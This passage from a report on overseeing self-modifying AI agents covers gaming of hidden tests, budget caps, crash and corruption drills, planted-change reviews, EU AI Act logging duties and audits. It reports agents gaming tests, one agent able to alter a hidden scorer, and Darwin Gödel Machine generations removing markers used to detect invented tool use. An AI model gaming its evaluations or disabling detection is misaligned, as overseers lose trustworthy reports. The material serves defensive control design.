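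This result is encouraging because AIDE² didn't select for it. But the final agent still gamed the test in 32% of cases, and the fall from 55% is a difference of only nine cases, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the cases are independent. Srikanth and colleagues don't report a comparison run with visible grades, so we can't tell whether hiding the grades caused the fall. One accepted edit added a reminder that a hidden test would determine the final score, which may have helped.

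The research agent couldn't see the grades, but the agent that rewrote its code received the average grade of every earlier version. It could therefore gradually adapt its rewrites to the hidden tasks without seeing the data. Hiding individual answers makes direct cheating harder, but repeatedly selecting changes by their average grade can still overfit the research agent to those tasks.

An agent may also be able to affect a test it can't see. One of AIDE²'s hidden scoring programs crashed on all its cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues treat the patch as a repair, and nothing suggests that the agent was cheating. But its code could evidently change how a hidden evaluation ran, and a different patch might have used the same access to inflate the score. The hidden scorer therefore has to be protected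 code as well.

Hidden data can't fix a bad scoring rule either. The Infinity Machine also graded the planet catalogue on later observations that the agents couldn't see. On that hidden test, the catalogue got 77.5 points from the first scorer and 21.75 from the corrected one, so the hidden score was inflated by a similar factor to the public score. For tasks with an exact checking program, the hidden score came from running the same program again, so any mistake in the rule would have affected both scores.

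Another option is to choose changes without using task scores. ELITE, the system that combines compatible edits after checking that they run, raised its agent's success rate on 60 programming tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reports 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which both use task scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over ELITE is less than two tasks.

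ELITE doesn't use task scores, so it can't favour a version that scored well by luck. But it checks only that the new agent works as a program, so a change that made the agent careless with private data could pass every check. ELITE is also 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the same time limit could allow many more changes.

### Safety tests and a limit on accepted changes

The five small programming tasks in the Infinity Machine's gate don't test safety. An operator could add safety tests that check whether the agent stays within its permissions, reports failed tests honestly and stops when told to. The gate allows small drops in ordinary scores, but it shouldn't allow any on the safety tests.

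The closest measured example is the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment on invented tool use, in which one generation reduced it and another removed the markers used to detect it. Safety tests can evidently guide self-modification usefully, but once the gate rewards high scores on them, an agent may raise its score by defeating the tests. The operator should keep some safety tests out of the gate and use them only to decide when to stop and investigate.

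Safety tests also need many trials to detect rare failures. If an agent passes all 60 trials of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. An operator could run a small set of trials for every proposal and the full set before a new generation gets access to anything important.

A limit on the number of accepted changes would address slow decline more directly. If each change can lower a score by at most 0.03, a limit of five allows a total loss of at most 0.15. The limit has to cover the whole line of generations, because a per-run limit would reset with each new run, as a spending cap does. When the agent reaches the limit, a person could compare the current version with the fixed early version on fresh tasks, then either allow another five changes or roll back.

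Counting accepted changes can also expose false gains. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks can improve by at most 40 percentage points. If the log records 25 accepted changes that each gained two points, and no losses, the gains total 50 points, so some of them can't be real.

Srikanth and colleagues limited how many changes AIDE² could propose, not how many it could accept, so their results don't measure how many improvements it would miss under a limit on acceptances. With a limit of five accepted changes, AIDE² would have paused for review after step 47, with two useful changes still to find. Such a limit also doesn't prevent a single very harmful change.

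## Testing the controls and meeting legal record-keeping duties

An operator can find many faults in a budget cap or an event log by deliberately causing failures before a long run. Starting in December 2027, European law will require logs for some AI systems. Records of these tests can help show an outsider that the logs work.

### Six tests before a long run

The tests should run on a copy of the system with dummy versions of its outside services, so that if a control fails, the agent can't email a customer or delete real files. It also helps to replace the language model with a small program that returns prepared replies, because the tests then cost almost nothing and the operator can write replies that request exactly the call or edit a control should stop.

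| Test | What the operator does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cap | Sets a cap of $1 and has eight sub-agents each request a call that costs $0.30 | The meter allows three calls and refuses five. Spending plus reservations never exceeds $1, and no calls follow the stop |
| Kill the run mid-edit | Kills the process after it has changed one file of two | The running generation is unchanged, the half-edited copy never starts, and no sub-agent or rented machine keeps working |
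| Restart on different hardware | Stops after one step and restarts with twice as many processors | Earlier spending still counts, the meter recalculates the cost of a step, and the scoring money stays reserved |
| Corrupt the log | Changes a number in an old entry, then repeats the change and recalculates every later fingerprint | The system refuses to start after the simple change. A fingerprint held outside the system exposes the full rewrite |
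| Plant a bad change | Submits a harmful edit without telling the reviewers | Someone blocks it before it takes effect or, for changes that people review later, by the deadline |
| Restore an earlier generation | Goes back at least five generations with no money left for model calls | Every editable file and memory store matches its logged fingerprint, and the log keeps the abandoned generations |

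The operator should write down the pass conditions before testing. The Claude Agent SDK, for example, checks spending after each response, so it would fail the cap test as written. Its operator could put a stricter meter in front of the model, or state how much overshoot is acceptable and test against that figure.

The operator has to kill the program abruptly, because a request to stop would give it time to clean up, which a power failure would not. They should repeat the test before the edit, between the two files, after scoring but before the gate's decision reaches the log, and just after the switch to the new generation.

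An agent restarted on different hardware may reasonably do different work, so the restart test checks only the accounting. In the restore test, matching fingerprints are better evidence than a similar benchmark score, because scores vary by chance.

Most of these tests need repeating only when someone changes the protected code or updates the kit the agent runs on. The planted-change test needs repeating on a regular schedule because it also tests the reviewers, whose workload and attention vary from week to week.

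### Timing the discovery of a bad change

Someone outside the review team should write the planted change and give a sealed description of it to a third person, so that nobody later mistakes the change for the agent's own work. The change should look ordinary. A good candidate is an edit labeled "simplify file tool" that stops the agent from checking that it is in its own folder before it deletes files.

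The clock starts when the proposal enters the log and stops when someone blocks the change or halts the run. An unread alert doesn't stop it. If discovery takes 30 hours, an agent working at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of one round every four hours will complete seven more rounds in that time, and some of the new versions may descend from the bad one.

Catching one planted change is weak evidence that the review works. If the reviewers catch ten planted changes out of ten, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate below 90% would take 29 catches in a row. An operator could plant one or two changes a month and add up the results, as long as the review procedure stays roughly the same.

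At least one planted change should try to write to the spending meter or the scorer. The file permissions should block it before any reviewer sees it. The Infinity Machine's gate has never received such an edit, so its operator would learn from this test.

### GuardrailLoop's crash and corruption tests

GuardrailLoop is a useful model for the crash and corruption tests because Ma and Wu specified every failure point. For each of ten random seeds, they completed a two-round simulated run without interruption. They then repeated the run 24 times, crashing it at a different point each time and letting it resume. Eighteen crashes came before, during and after each of the six stages of a round, with the "during" crash just before the system saved the stage's result. Three came in the middle of training, and three in an optional period of reflection when the system is idle.

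This produced 240 crashed runs, and Ma and Wu compared each with its uninterrupted counterpart. All 240 had the same outcome, meaning the same final decision, simulated compute use, scores, saved models and accepted changes. Ma and Wu also compared the sequences of recorded steps, ignoring clock times and the entries that a recovery normally adds, and found that only 210 runs matched.

The other 30 runs each made one extra call to the planner, the component that chooses tasks and changes. The crash came before the system had saved the planner's result, so the system had to call the planner again after restarting. This happened every time at three of the 24 crash points and never at the other 21, so the rate in practice depends on where crashes occur and may differ from the one in eight seen here.

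The extra call did no harm in GuardrailLoop because its planner follows fixed rules and gave the same answer twice. A language model might propose a different self-modification the second time. The operator would pay for both proposals, but the log might show only one, so a reader would undercount the agent's attempts. Saving each reply as soon as it arrives, before the agent acts on it, would make repeat calls rarer.

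To test how the system handles corruption, Ma and Wu damaged seven things in turn: the policy file, the evaluation file, a saved model, a training snapshot, the contents of a log entry, an entry's fingerprint, and the log itself, by deleting an entry from the middle. They ran each test with ten seeds, and the system refused to continue in all 70 cases. In ten further cases, the last log entry was only half written, and the system cut off the fragment and resumed.

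An ordinary crash can leave half an entry at the end of a log, but damage to a complete entry suggests a disk fault or an edit, so a person should look at it before the run continues.

Ma and Wu also tested the system's filters on 176 model outputs. Most were attempts to set a protected field, such as the budget, with the field's name capitalised differently or nested inside other data. The filters handled all 176 correctly. However, the list of protected names appears in two parts of the program, which Ma and Wu call a maintenance hazard. A developer who adds a name to only one list would leave a gap in the protection.

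These results show that the program behaves as specified in the cases tested, which all used one shirt-folding simulator with a rule-following planner. The crash points don't cover every kind of storage, operating-system or network failure, and the ten seeds vary the simulated noise, not the hardware or the model provider. Ma and Wu call the main danger "safety theater", meaning mistaking what holds in a simulator for safety in deployment. An operator can copy their method but needs to run the tests on the real system.

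### Actions that may have happened before a crash

A repeated request matters most when it has an effect outside the system. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send $500, and the agent's machine crashes before logging the reply. As with an interrupted model call, the log alone doesn't show whether the request succeeded, so the program can't determine whether to repeat it.

More careful logging can't remove this uncertainty, because the payment is made on one machine and logged on another, and a crash can always happen between the two.

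A request identifier solves the problem if the outside service supports it:

1. Protected code writes the complete request and a unique identifier, such as "run 12, step 340", to the log.
2. It sends the request with the identifier.
3. The service makes the payment and stores the identifier with the result.
4. After a crash, protected code sends the same request with the same identifier.
5. The service finds the identifier and returns the stored result without paying again. If it has no record of the identifier, it makes the payment for the first time.

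A retried request has to reuse the identifier saved in the log, because the receiving service would treat a new identifier as a new request. Protected code should also resend the saved text instead of asking the model to write it again, since the model might choose another amount or recipient under the same identifier. Some services may delete old identifiers, so an operator who restarts a run after several weeks needs another way to check whether the original request went through.

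If a service doesn't accept identifiers, the program may be able to look up whether the action happened, for instance in a list of recent payments. If it can't, whether to retry depends on which would be worse, repeating the action or missing it. Downloading a file twice is harmless, but a person should decide whether to repeat a payment or a public post. The operator can test this with a dummy payment service by crashing the program after it sends a payment but before it logs it. The system passes if the dummy service pays exactly once.

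### Which systems European law requires to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, or AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Self-modification doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that fixes software bugs would usually fall outside both groups, but one that ranks job applicants would generally fall under Annex III.

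According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the basic duty is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside copies of the log.

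Articles 19 and 26 set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and Article 26 to deployers, who use it in their work. Both groups must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think it may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use, which gives them a legal reason to make sure their kill switch works.

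Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for a self-modifying agent. Hope, the Ouroboros agent, has been running since February 2026. An operator who deleted its log entries after six months would have lost the record of its earliest edits, even though later versions may still contain those edits. A better rule would be to keep the entry for each change until six months after the last version containing that change goes out of use.

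None of these articles sets a budget cap, and neither does Article 43, which covers the assessment of high-risk systems. An operator could comply with all four and still let an agent spend without limit.

The duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its preamble, the reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. The postponement doesn't mention the section of the Act that contains Article 43, but an assessment under that article has little to check until the other requirements apply.

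Under the European Union rule, a system already in use on those dates is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The rule doesn't specify who must make the change, so a self-modifying agent could presumably end its own exemption by editing itself. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### Changes that a provider plans in advance

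Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process the Act calls a conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this without an outside assessor. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

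The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

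It is unclear how far this exception covers an agent that rewrites its scaffold. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the preamble to the Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a self-modifying agent well. But it also gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, and some agents change their own architecture.

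The case for the exception looks strongest when an agent chooses from a fixed catalogue. If a provider tests and documents ten prompts for a recruitment agent, and the agent later switches from one to another, the provider has a good argument that it planned the change. The argument is much weaker if the agent writes a tool that searches for applicants' social media accounts, because nobody assessed that tool. A provider might try to document a procedure, such as "any edit that passes these tests", but Article 43 doesn't settle whether such a broad description is enough.

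A high-risk agent's log should record whether each accepted change was planned and which part of the technical documentation covers it. Protected code should reject an unplanned change or hold it until the provider decides whether a new assessment is needed.

### Unfinished logging standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished.

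The European adoption of this standard will come later; iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a publication date of June 14, 2027. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the AI Act. It went out for formal comment on May 28, 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of May 30, 2027. If both publication dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt before their duties begin.

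Providers who follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Neither draft has that status yet. A provider can still use the drafts to plan a log, but should expect to revise it.

A log that meets a technical standard may still omit how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is an interpretation of Article 12, whose text doesn't mention records of how people used the system. The advice is still good for agents that modify themselves, because a log entry showing that a person approved an edit is more useful if it also shows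 what that person saw.

### What an outside auditor should ask to see

The law will require some audits. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An operator outside its scope may still want an audit to satisfy a customer or an insurer, and the auditor could make much the same requests.

| Ask to see | What to check |
|---|---|
| The list of protected files | An attempt to edit them from the agent's account fails while the auditor watches |
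| Results of the six tests, including failures | The tests are more recent than the last change to the protected code |
| The provider's bills for a month | They match the spending meter |
| A fingerprint of the log from an outside party | It matches the log, and so does the number of entries |
| A change that the auditor picks | The operator can rebuild the versions before and after it, and a separate service has a record of the approval |
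| The person responsible for reviews | This person can stop a run, and knows when to do so and whom to call |
| The retention settings for this agent's logs | Someone can retrieve an old entry during the visit |

Documents alone are often not enough to show human oversight or record retention. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies present an organisational chart as proof of oversight when they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened. Many also have a retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system.

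The auditor should trace changes in both directions. Tracing an archived version to its log entry can reveal a change that nobody recorded. Tracing a log entry to the files can reveal an invented or altered entry. The sample also needs to be large enough. If an auditor checks a random 20 of Hope's 1,085 commits and finds no fault, up to about 14% of the commits could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

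### Personal data in the log

A complete log can contain a lot of personal information. A full record of Hope's model calls, for example, would include messages from the thousands of people it has dealt with. Such a log helps an investigator find out why the agent changed, but it also exposes private conversations to anyone who has access to it or steals it.

The AI Act doesn't override data protection law. Article 26 allows other laws, especially data protection law, to change the six-month minimum. Under the EU's general data protection rules, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can sometimes demand its deletion. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep every message indefinitely.

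An operator can reduce the conflict by splitting the log. Entries about self-modifications usually need little personal data, so the operator can keep them for years. It can delete raw traces with users' messages much sooner, subject to any legal minimum. If messages are the evidence for an edit, the operator can often keep a note such as "three users reported the wrong date" instead of the full text.

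If the hash chain contains only the fingerprint of a personal text, the operator can delete the text and log the deletion without breaking the chain. But a plain fingerprint can reveal a short text. Someone could recover a ten-digit phone number, for example, by calculating the fingerprints of all ten billion possibilities and looking for a match. The log writer should therefore add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

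Once the operator deletes the message that led to a decision, nobody can replay that decision exactly, and an auditor can confirm only that a text existed and when the operator deleted it.

The operator of a self-modifying agent also has to look for personal data outside the log, because the agent may have copied a person's details into its memory, a prompt or a test case. Every generation archived since then may contain those details, and restoring one that does would bring them back after they were deleted. Protected code should keep a list of deletions that doesn't repeat the personal data, and apply it to each restored generation before the agent starts.
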